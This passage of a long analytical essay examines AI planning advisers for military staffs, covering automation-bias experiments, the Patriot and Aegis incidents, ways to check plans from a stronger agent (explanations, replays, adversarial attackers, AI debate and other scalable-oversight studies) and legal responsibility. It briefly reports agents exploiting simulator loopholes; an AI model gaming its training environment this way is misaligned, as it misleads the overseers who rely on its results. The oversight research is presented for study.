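| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who know they are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five practice questions are only a rough measure of ability.

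The last row of the table is probably misleading, because the analysis apparently includes trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the algorithm contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets who each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. The public's numbers match in the same way. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the algorithm confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice, and the experiment wouldn't support the claim that cadets reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The cadets' advantage in resisting bad advice probably still holds, because people who are usually right at first have more chances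 to be misled.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5% of the time) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would often be sensible. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the better description was no reason to trust it more. An officer who is swayed by such descriptions will also be swayed when a contractor exaggerates how well a system has been tested.

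Serving personnel may be more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was greatest when a strike risked high collateral damage. This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence that their aversion was a mistake, since an officer may reasonably demand more proof before a strike that could kill many civilians.

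Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, comes closest to the level at which planners work. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, varying the features of each hypothetical system. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. But the survey measured stated attitudes, and an officer who says they value human control may still accept the top-ranked plan when tired. None of these experiments gave officers a flawed AI-recommended course of action and measured how many adopted it.

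### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses evidence from real operations to compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track and identify aircraft and missiles and, in their most automatic mode, fire without a human command. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy preferred human decisions, and several sailors could work on identifying a radar track even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

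During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was only semi-automatic and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Critics blamed training by rote drills, and crews had learned to trust Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The F-18 shootdown came after the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control.

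The crews also had to identify missile attacks that were rare compared with aircraft flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. If the system had observed every sortie and mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones. Most of its alarms would have been wrong despite its 99.9% accuracy on friendly aircraft. A planning adviser that warned of rare events, such as a surprise attack, could have the same problem. Its overall accuracy would be a poor guide to whether planners should believe a particular warning.

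In the Aegis case, by contrast, the crew did not act on correct information from the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The West Point study describes the crew as rejecting the machine's output, while *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a crew under extreme stress that did not seem to recognise the information. If the second account is right, the crew misread the machine more than they distrusted it.

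In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding instead blames both accidents on flaws in how the military buys and develops software. He also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which long, continuous operation made the computer's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. If Ding is right, better training for users would have dealt with only part of the problem. We also can't tell from the accidents whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer without knowing how often each succeeded.

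### How planning differs from identifying aircraft

Each participant in the aircraft experiments spent a few seconds alone on a question with a known answer, while a planning staff may spend days on one that nobody can answer with certainty. The extra time should help planners notice bad advice, and colleagues may catch what one officer misses. But participants in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, and no such guide exists for a campaign plan. The error rates from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often planning staffs would err.

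Feedback is the greatest difference. Participants learned immediately after each practice round whether they were right, so they had some idea of their own ability. A staff carries out one plan, perhaps months later, and never sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. Even a good plan may fail because of bad luck or a clever enemy.

Suppose an AI adviser's plans succeed 70% of the time and the staff's own plans 60%. A researcher would need to observe about 350 operations with each kind of plan to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No staff will fight that many comparable operations, so planners will have to learn when to trust the adviser mainly from exercises and simulations, and simulated results share the simulation's errors.

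### What makes planners defer

*Time pressure* probably increases reliance. In the nine-country experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so we can't separate the two effects. An AI adviser can create time pressure as well as relieve it. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) discusses how decision-support systems affect human judgement and how they let armies generate and attack more targets, faster. In an example from the West Point study, 20 people using the US military's Maven targeting system matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with a staff of over 2,000, so each person would have far more targets to review if people still had to review every one.

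A record of success can also make people careless. Patriot crews trusted a system that had done well in an earlier war against a different mix of aircraft and missiles. The West Point study cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. If a wargaming agent arrived with thousands of victories, a staff might easily forget that they came from one simulation. A visible failure can have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system once it had failed, so one unlucky operation might lead a staff to stop using a good system.

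The evidence on *explanations* is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people did with AI. In the 2026 update, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments with explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But greater acceptance helps only if the advice is good, and a fluent explanation can make a bad plan sound as reasonable as a good one. If a language model explains an RL agent's choice, its explanation may not describe what led to that choice.

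Rank has received less attention. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between officers of different ranks, but he asked each officer separately. In a headquarters, a major may have to contradict a recommendation that a general has already praised. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms for how subordinates adopt AI. Kahn and colleagues add that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who followed such a procedure would rely on the algorithm too much without showing automation bias.

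### Losing the ability to plan

An AI adviser may also weaken the skill that planners need to catch its mistakes. The usual example comes from aviation. In 2009, ice caused Air France Flight 447 to receive inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall, despite the computer's warnings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes the crash to human error and poor design, including a confusing flood of alerts. It also reports the concern that automation had left pilots too little practice in flying manually.

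In the earlier example, the planner gained 1.5 right answers by overriding the adviser in ten unfamiliar cases. If lack of practice reduced the planner's accuracy from 75% to 65%, the gain would shrink to 0.5, and at 60% it would disappear. The loss would be hard to notice, because the pair would still do well in the 90 ordinary cases.

Nobody appears to have measured such a decline among military planners. The Australian Army Research Centre warns of a related "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose practice in making ethical judgements, but this too is a prediction. *AutoAnalysis* cautions that its results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Officers' skills could even improve if they use the adviser as an opponent, since Go players improved when they could study an AI's reasoning. The effect probably depends on who writes the first plan, because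 officers practise planning when they draft a plan and watch an agent defeat it, but not when they only approve the agent's drafts.

### Do the remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy. The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare two groups of people and don't test a training course. The nine-country results suggest that a little knowledge could increase reliance, so a one-hour introduction to AI might be worse than none. A better course would teach officers where their own AI adviser fails, so they know when to override it.

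Such training would also go out of date, because retraining an RL adviser could change its weaknesses. Officers would need a new briefing, and probably new practice, after each major update. Boeing did not adequately inform pilots when it added software called MCAS to its 737 Max, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links that software to two crashes and a near miss, with 346 deaths in total.

Another remedy is to have planners decide before they see the advice. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this in every round, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped. It isn't a complete cure, because the young public sample still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. It might also make planners cling to their first idea. But it keeps officers in practice and produces a record of what they would have done alone, which is needed to tell whether the adviser improved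 the decision. Analysts in the Naval War College's Global 21 game did something similar when they kept the AI's findings separate from their own. If time is short, a staff could have planners decide first in a random sample of its exercises.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. For a planning adviser, the display could even mislead, because the margin of error on a plan's average score leaves out errors in the simulation's rules. A planner who sees "62 ± 0.6" may conclude that the adviser is almost certain how the plan would do in a real war. Warnings can also lose their effect. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

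Dividing the work looks more promising than asking a person to approve or reject a finished answer. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, relative both to people alone and to whichever partner does better alone. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had only four such results, whose average gain could not be distinguished from zero. Still, it fits the override example, because each side does the part it is better at. Officers could set the objectives, political limits and acceptable losses, while the agent searches for the enemy move most likely to defeat the plan. They would still need a way to check the agent's contribution, but they wouldn't have to accept or reject an entire campaign at once.

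### The cost of ignoring good advice

Supporters of AI advice can reply that human planners have biases too, and that the crew of the *Vincennes* made a terrible mistake even though they had the correct information available. Decisions made with the adviser should be compared with those a staff would make without it, not with perfect decisions.

The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment suggests how much a staff might lose by refusing AI help. The service reported that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable. The best AI systems took under a minute, and 97% of their options were viable. If officers replaced a random fifth of these systems' options with their own, the viable share would fall to about 87%.

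These figures compare the best AI systems with typical human performance, which favors the machines. A viable plan could work, but it may still be much worse than the alternatives. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier test in the same series, the software was only about as accurate as people. In one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Officers would have been right to be wary of the first version, but the same level of doubt could have been too much after the adjustment.

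Under-use therefore does the most harm in short, repetitive tasks where testers have measured both the software and the people, such as matching aircraft to targets. Nobody has comparable measurements for a whole campaign. A staff that rejects an adviser's campaign plan may be rejecting a better plan than its own, but it can't tell how likely that is from the adviser's past accuracy, so it has to examine the plan itself.

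## How can people check a plan from an agent that plans better than they do?

If an agent plans better than its users, they can't check its plans by asking whether they would have done the same. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it was one of the best moves of the match. In the fourth game AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with a mistake and lost. Its estimate of its chances of winning didn't fall until several moves after the mistake.

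A staff would have to tell good plans from bad ones before the battle. A single enemy reply that defeats a plan is enough to show that it is bad, but showing that it is good would mean ruling out every reply, and there are far too many to try. The most useful way to check a plan is therefore to look for a specific way it could fail, because officers can examine that failure without being better planners than the agent.

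### Reading the objectives on a map

A hierarchical agent seems easier to check because it sets intermediate objectives. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (2020) lists better interpretability as a benefit of having people choose the subgoals. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes systems that show users the agent's current subgoal or its plan as a tree.

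In Black's design, an officer could draw every operating area and objective area on the map and see at once if two managers had picked the same town or if nobody was covering a bridge. If the units followed scripts, the officer could also work out roughly how they would fight inside each area. These checks aren't possible with a network that moves 27 units directly.

But the map shows where the agent is sending its units, not why. Black and Darken list "black-box decision-making processes" among the weaknesses of RL, and the manager is the black box in their hybrid agent. The scripted units are predictable, but the manager's learned choice of area is not, and that is the choice a commander would most want explained. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical RL, finds a similar lack of transparency in some other methods of selecting subgoals.

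Suppose a manager sends its units to an area that contains a city and a damaged enemy. An officer could remove the city from the simulated board and have the manager choose again. If it picks a different area, the city affected its first choice. This helps explain the choice, but there may be no single aim behind it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that there is no known objective method for determining an agent's "true" sub-goal.

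An objective area can also mislead people checking the plan. Black's scripted units attack any enemy they meet on the way to their area, so a manager could learn to order them to a worthless place because the route passes a weak enemy. If the levels train together, orders may even take on meanings that differ from their plain ones. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) prevents this by freezing a lower level that learned from human instructions, so the upper level has to use commands that the lower level has already learned to follow. Black gets some of the same protection by training one level at a time.

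Officers may interpret a plan's objectives correctly and still not see that the plan is bad. Black reports that replays of his seven commanders showed sensible choices, yet all seven lost heavily on average. People who watched only the replays might have approved those choices.

### Do explanations help people understand the agent?

Several studies have tested whether explanations help people understand agents in games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation with 124 participants and a simple real-time strategy game: saliency maps, which highlight what the agent focuses on, and reward bars, which break down the agent's predicted reward by type. Only participants given both explanations understood the agent significantly better than those given neither.

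Reward bars would suit a combat simulation. A forecast of 60 points might consist of 70 for holding a city, 20 for damage to the enemy and −30 for losses. An officer who knew that the city had no military value would see that the plan's score depended on holding it.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a harder test using the arcade game *Ms. Pacman*. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. The agents used DQN and trained for 10 million steps, like many of Black's. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

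| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The videos were the only explanation that worked for all four goals. Even with videos, people identified the goal of the agent trained to lose lives in only 45 of 100 cases. In 49 cases, they thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. This is the most worrying result for planners, because people tended to find a sensible purpose in behaviour that had none. People did slightly better with the reward forecast for this agent, at 50.5%, because it was the only agent whose forecast rewards were negative.

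Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use did not correlate with their accuracy, and when the explanation described the next action, they were right less often the more confident they were. So a staff should choose an explanation tool by giving officers agents with known faults and counting how many faults they find, rather than by asking whether they like the tool.

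Experts with better access to an agent can find serious errors. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), developers examined the future positions that a strategy-game agent had considered in games it lost. At one point the agent predicted a certain win from any of its top 22 actions. It also predicted that a base's health would rise, which was impossible under the rules. This kind of inspection requires an agent that looks ahead, which Black's DQN agents don't do.

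A structured procedure also seems to help. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted the after-action review, in which soldiers go through what happened in an exercise and why. People who used the procedure found an agent's faults more effectively than people who didn't. Officers already know how to run such reviews, so this would be one of the easier methods to adopt.

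### How far can planners trust the agent's own forecast?

An adviser could also report how well it expects a plan to do. But Black's score predictors show that such a forecast may be of little help to a staff choosing a plan.

In his experiment with eight behaviours on 5×5 boards, each predictor learned from 4 million positions, each labelled with the game's final score. In tests, the predictions were off by an average of 65 to 80 points, in games whose scores ranged from −640 to 640. They were typically about twice as accurate in the last third of the game as in the first.

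These forecasts were good enough to help Black's selector. But a staff chooses its plan before the battle, when the forecasts are least accurate. Suppose the average error is 96 points at the start and 48 near the end, which fits Black's figures. If one plan is really 50 points better than another and the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the better plan will have the higher forecast about 62% of the time at the start and 72% near the end. Forecasts for similar plans probably share some of their errors, which would make the comparison more reliable.

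The forecasts also get worse higher up the hierarchy. The table gives the ranges across the predictors at each level of Black's three-level system:

| Level | Average error in points | Share of the variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 19–67 | 89–98% |
| Managers | 57–106 | 86–94% |
| Commanders | 408–690 | 50–68% |

Scores vary more in larger battles, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. Forecasting is hardest at the start of the game, when a commander makes one of its two decisions. Over many games, the average scores of the best and worst learned commanders differed by 163 points, much less than the typical error of a single forecast.

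A forecast of 200 points also applies only to play against the Pass-Agg script. A staff with enough time should instead play each plan to the end against several opponents and use the actual scores. Those scores still depend on the simulation's rules, but not on the predictor's errors.

### Replaying the plan with one thing changed

Replays can also show why a plan wins. If an officer believes it wins because of a flank attack, the officer can remove the attack and replay the plan. If the plan still wins, that explanation is wrong.

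In an example from *Compiled Agency* (2026), AI coding agents wrote and revised programs that played *Civilization*. Five settlers had each died the turn after they were built. The coding agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, but settlers still died when it replayed the game. It then changed the program to build settlers only when there was surplus food. In a replay with the same seed, the number that fixes a game's random events, a new settler survived. In two long sessions that the researchers reread in full, the agent revised or rejected its own explanation in 26% of such investigations. Military staff who accepted the first plausible explanation of a plan's success would presumably often be wrong too.

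In a simulation with more chance than Atlatl, the staff should repeat the comparison with many seeds.

The staff should also test a plan against each of Black's scripts. This would take little effort and might expose a plan that works only because of how Pass-Agg behaves.

Replays are worse at finding failures that require several things to go wrong together. With 20 true-or-false assumptions, a staff can test each change on its own in 20 runs and every pair in 190, but testing every combination would take over a million. So officers have to guess which combinations matter, and a plan from an agent that plans better than they do may depend on one they wouldn't think of.

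### Training an opponent to defeat the plan

The staff can search for those combinations by freezing the plan and training a second agent that is rewarded only for defeating it. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* similarly recommends regular tests during training against a commander that follows doctrine or another learning agent. It also warns that agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator and that developers often discover this only when they investigate the trained agent's behaviour.

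If the attacker wins, officers can watch the decisive moves and check whether it exploited a loophole in the rules or did something a real enemy could do. If it exploited a loophole, they fix the rule and train the attacker again.

If the attacker fails to defeat a plan, the plan may be sound or the attacker may be weak. The staff can judge which is more likely by first testing the attacker on plans with deliberate flaws. Suppose three plans in ten contain a serious flaw. If an attacker that finds 90% of flaws fails to defeat a plan, the chance that the plan has a serious flaw falls from 30% to about 4%. If the attacker finds only half of flaws, the chance falls to about 18%.

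These percentages are probably too optimistic, because people have to think of a flaw before they can plant it, which likely makes deliberate flaws easier to find than real ones. The Go attacks also suggest that a new attacker may succeed after earlier ones have failed. Attackers also can't test a plan against moves that the simulation doesn't allow.

### Comparing advisers and letting them argue

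Asking two advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each picks the worse of two plans in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, they are right 98.8% of the time when they agree. If they share five of those 10 errors, the figure is 94.4%, not much better than the 90% for one adviser. Two agents trained in the same simulation with the same reward probably share many errors, so a staff would learn more from a second adviser trained in a different simulation than from a copy of the first.

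When advisers disagree, they could argue before a human judge. Safety researchers proposed this method, called *debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one assigned answer, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%).

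The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is smaller than it looks, because there were only two answers and random guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, so the margin of error around 57.6% is roughly ten points either way. A larger pool that included people from the group experiments got 61.3% right, which is better evidence that debate helps, though almost four in ten of their answers were still wrong.

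Combining judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's votes and gave more weight to confident voters, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. A staff could copy this with little effort by having officers read the arguments separately and vote before they talk.

Replacing the officers with weaker AI judges is riskier. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of AI judges also tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so diversity made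 the discussion more likely to correct errors than to spread them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when an AI critic is useful. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at recognising errors, and the judge tended to treat its objections as evidence without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

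One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which is good news for a busy staff. The result also suggests that a military critic should give officers a specific enemy move to try in the simulation. For example, the staff can test the claim that "two enemy units can reach this bridge by turn 6" instead of arguing over whether "the left flank is exposed."

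Advisers could also work together to resolve their disagreement step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this did 6.3% better than debate when the AI judges were weakest, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The method may suit officers who can't follow an adversarial argument. But if the advisers settle on the same mistake, the judge has no disagreement to investigate.

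All these results come from questions with known answers, but campaign plans don't have known answers. The closest evidence is probably an earlier study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise. The study compared ways of supervising AI in four games, including a wargame, and supervision succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

### Recognising questions the agent can't answer

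Some errors are easier to avoid than to detect, and a program could help officers avoid them by warning when a situation differs from the agent's training. The simplest version would check whether each quantity falls within the range seen in training. Black trained his later managers on 10×10 boards with at most two cities, so the program could flag any board with three. But this check would miss a new arrangement of familiar pieces, while a check for exact matches would flag almost every battle.

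A more flexible method trains several copies of a score predictor from different random starting weights and raises a warning when their forecasts disagree. The copies will usually agree on positions like those in their training data. They may also make the same wrong forecast on unfamiliar positions, since they all learned from that data.

The staff can test the plan more directly by playing it to the end in the simulation and comparing the score with the forecast. On Black's 5×5 boards, an error of 70 points would be ordinary, while repeated errors of 400 would suggest that the network had never learned about such positions. This test would probably have exposed the problem with his unit-level predictors in the larger battle. But none of these warnings can reveal a feature of the real situation that nobody entered into the simulation.

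A staff can also limit which decisions it asks the agent about. Black did something like this when he confined his learned units to 5×5 areas, but he matched only the board size used in his tests. A useful restriction would match all the conditions under which the agent had performed well, including unit types, battle length and opponents.

The software should enforce that list, because users under pressure will be tempted to ask slightly larger questions each time. They could also split a large question into ten small, permitted ones. The agent might then recommend a good route for each of ten convoys while assuming each time that the same escort was available, so somebody would still have to check that the answers are compatible.

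### Will there be time to check?

Black wants AI to make decisions both better and faster, but these aims conflict when people have to check the plans. Suppose a staff takes 12 hours to write a plan and three to review it. Cutting the review would save a fifth of the total time. If an AI adviser writes the plan in a minute, the review takes up almost all of the total time, so it becomes the obvious thing to cut. The pressure to cut it grows if the enemy also plans in minutes, because positions may change before the review ends. Officers may then sign the approval form without examining the plan, especially if they already tend to defer to the machine.

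A headquarters can test whether reviewers are still checking plans carefully by occasionally inserting one with a known serious flaw and seeing whether they reject it. It can also record how often a review changes a plan. If reviewers approve 200 plans in a row without changes, either the adviser is extraordinarily good or the reviewers aren't really checking.

Defenders of AI planning can reply that this worry comes from targeting, where an officer may have to judge many targets in quick succession. A staff preparing a campaign may have days or weeks to check only a handful of plans. Most of the checks in this section also run on computers, so the staff could train an attacker or play thousands of games overnight and spend the next morning studying the plan's worst defeats.

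This reply is convincing for the initial plan, provided that officers use the time well. In the *Ms. Pacman* study, people who took longer were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325), so extra hours with the same explanation may help little. The reply is weaker once fighting starts and the staff has to revise its plan within the hour. Officers can prepare for this by checking the most likely branches in advance. If the battle takes a course nobody prepared for, officers will have the least time to check the agent's advice, and the situation is also most likely to be unfamiliar to the agent.

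## Who answers for a plan that a machine recommended?

When officers have too little time to check a machine's plan and people die as a result, the law places responsibility on the officers who planned and ordered the attack. But the plan may have been dangerous because of choices the machine's builders made years earlier, and most legal rules don't cover those builders.

### One plan and five people

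Suppose a brigade has to cut a railway that supplies the enemy. An AI adviser ranks four plans. Plan A, which seizes a junction inside a town, comes first with 71 points. Plan B, which seizes a junction in open country, comes second with 64. The commander chooses plan A. The fighting kills 12 civilians in the town, and the brigade loses many of its vehicles to attack drones, which the simulation leaves out.

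The *score designer* decided what the agent would try to achieve. Two years earlier, she had awarded points for holding towns and destroying enemy units, and none for sparing civilians. She could have foreseen that the agent would fight in towns without regard for the people living there. But she wrote the score for a practice opponent in officer training, and nobody consulted her when another office turned the agent into an adviser. Such reuse may become common. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires the US military to consider existing software before developing or buying anything new.

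The *developer* chose the training battles and decided when the agent was good enough to release. He knew that its training had included no attack drones. He couldn't have predicted that it would recommend plan A, because he never saw the plans and can't tell from its network why it recommends one plan over another.

The *tester* chose which battles to run before approving the adviser. She noticed the missing drones and mentioned them on page 60 of her report. A real tester might not notice such a gap. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that companies' proprietary systems may leave the Pentagon without the data it needs to examine them properly. It adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide testing of major weapons and assessment of the risk to civilians.

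The staff officer, who had never seen page 60, entered the plans into the simulation. He had an intelligence report that families were still sheltering in the town, but the program had no field for civilians.

The commander had 40 minutes, a map and a list of scores. She could have asked who was in the town, but she had much less reason to ask about drones, because nobody had told her that the simulation ignored them.

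Everyone who worked on the plan before it reached the commander knew of at least one flaw in it, but only she could reject the plan.

### What the law requires of planners and commanders

The most relevant legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military and to take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. They must also refrain from an attack if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

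These duties clearly cover the staff officer and the commander, and using an adviser doesn't relieve them of any of these duties. The score designer, the developer and the tester didn't plan an attack, so Article 57 probably doesn't cover them.

Under a less familiar paragraph of the same article, attackers who can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Attacking either junction would cut the railway. If the simulation's errors could easily account for the seven-point gap between the two plans, the plans arguably offer a similar advantage, and the law then favours plan B. A ranked list hides this because it puts plan A first regardless of the size of the gap.

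An adviser may also raise the legal standard a staff must meet, because what counts as feasible depends partly on the staff's tools. A staff that could compare the danger to civilians in four plans within minutes would have little excuse for not doing so.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A program is not a member of those forces and can't commit a crime, so Article 28 doesn't make a commander liable for its mistakes. The article could apply if soldiers committed crimes while carrying out the plan.

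The commander could be directly liable for ordering an unlawful attack. But under the Rome Statute, launching a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly believed the families had left would probably not be guilty of this crime, even if she had been careless.

National military law can punish carelessness. In the United States, negligent dereliction of duty is an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers service members but usually not a contractor's employees. A state may have to answer even when no individual does, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything members of its armed forces do.

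Article 36 of the protocol could require a legal review of the adviser before anyone uses it. A state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether planning software is a means or method of warfare. The case for a review is stronger if the software nominates targets than if it only ranks plans that officers have written. The review would establish whether using the adviser is lawful, but it would not establish whether the advice is good.

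The United Kingdom is a party to both treaties. China is a party to Additional Protocol I but not to the Rome Statute. The United States has ratified neither, although it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law. Losing a battle isn't unlawful under either treaty, so the brigade's lost vehicles are a matter for the army, not an international court.

### Where the US weapons directive stops

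The best-known US rules on military autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended mission can require new approvals.

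These rules would have helped in the example, where an office gave an old agent a new mission without consulting its designer. But the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover an adviser that only ranks plans.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets and directs forces, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". That would still exclude the brigade's adviser, because nothing happens until the commander gives an order. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the intended scope as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include an adviser.

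The difference would matter if the software also turned the approved plan into orders and revised them during the battle. The commander would then approve one plan in the morning, and the program could be directing a different one by the afternoon, so it would be hard to call the program an adviser.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a yearly review thereafter. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no public report of a new version has appeared. In July, Just Security noted that the term "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning, which will make it hard to define clearly which software it covers.

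NSPM-11 also ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which may matter more for planning tools. The memorandum itself leaves the question of combat harm largely open. Its accountability section makes commanders answer for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but doesn't address who answers for a bad plan.

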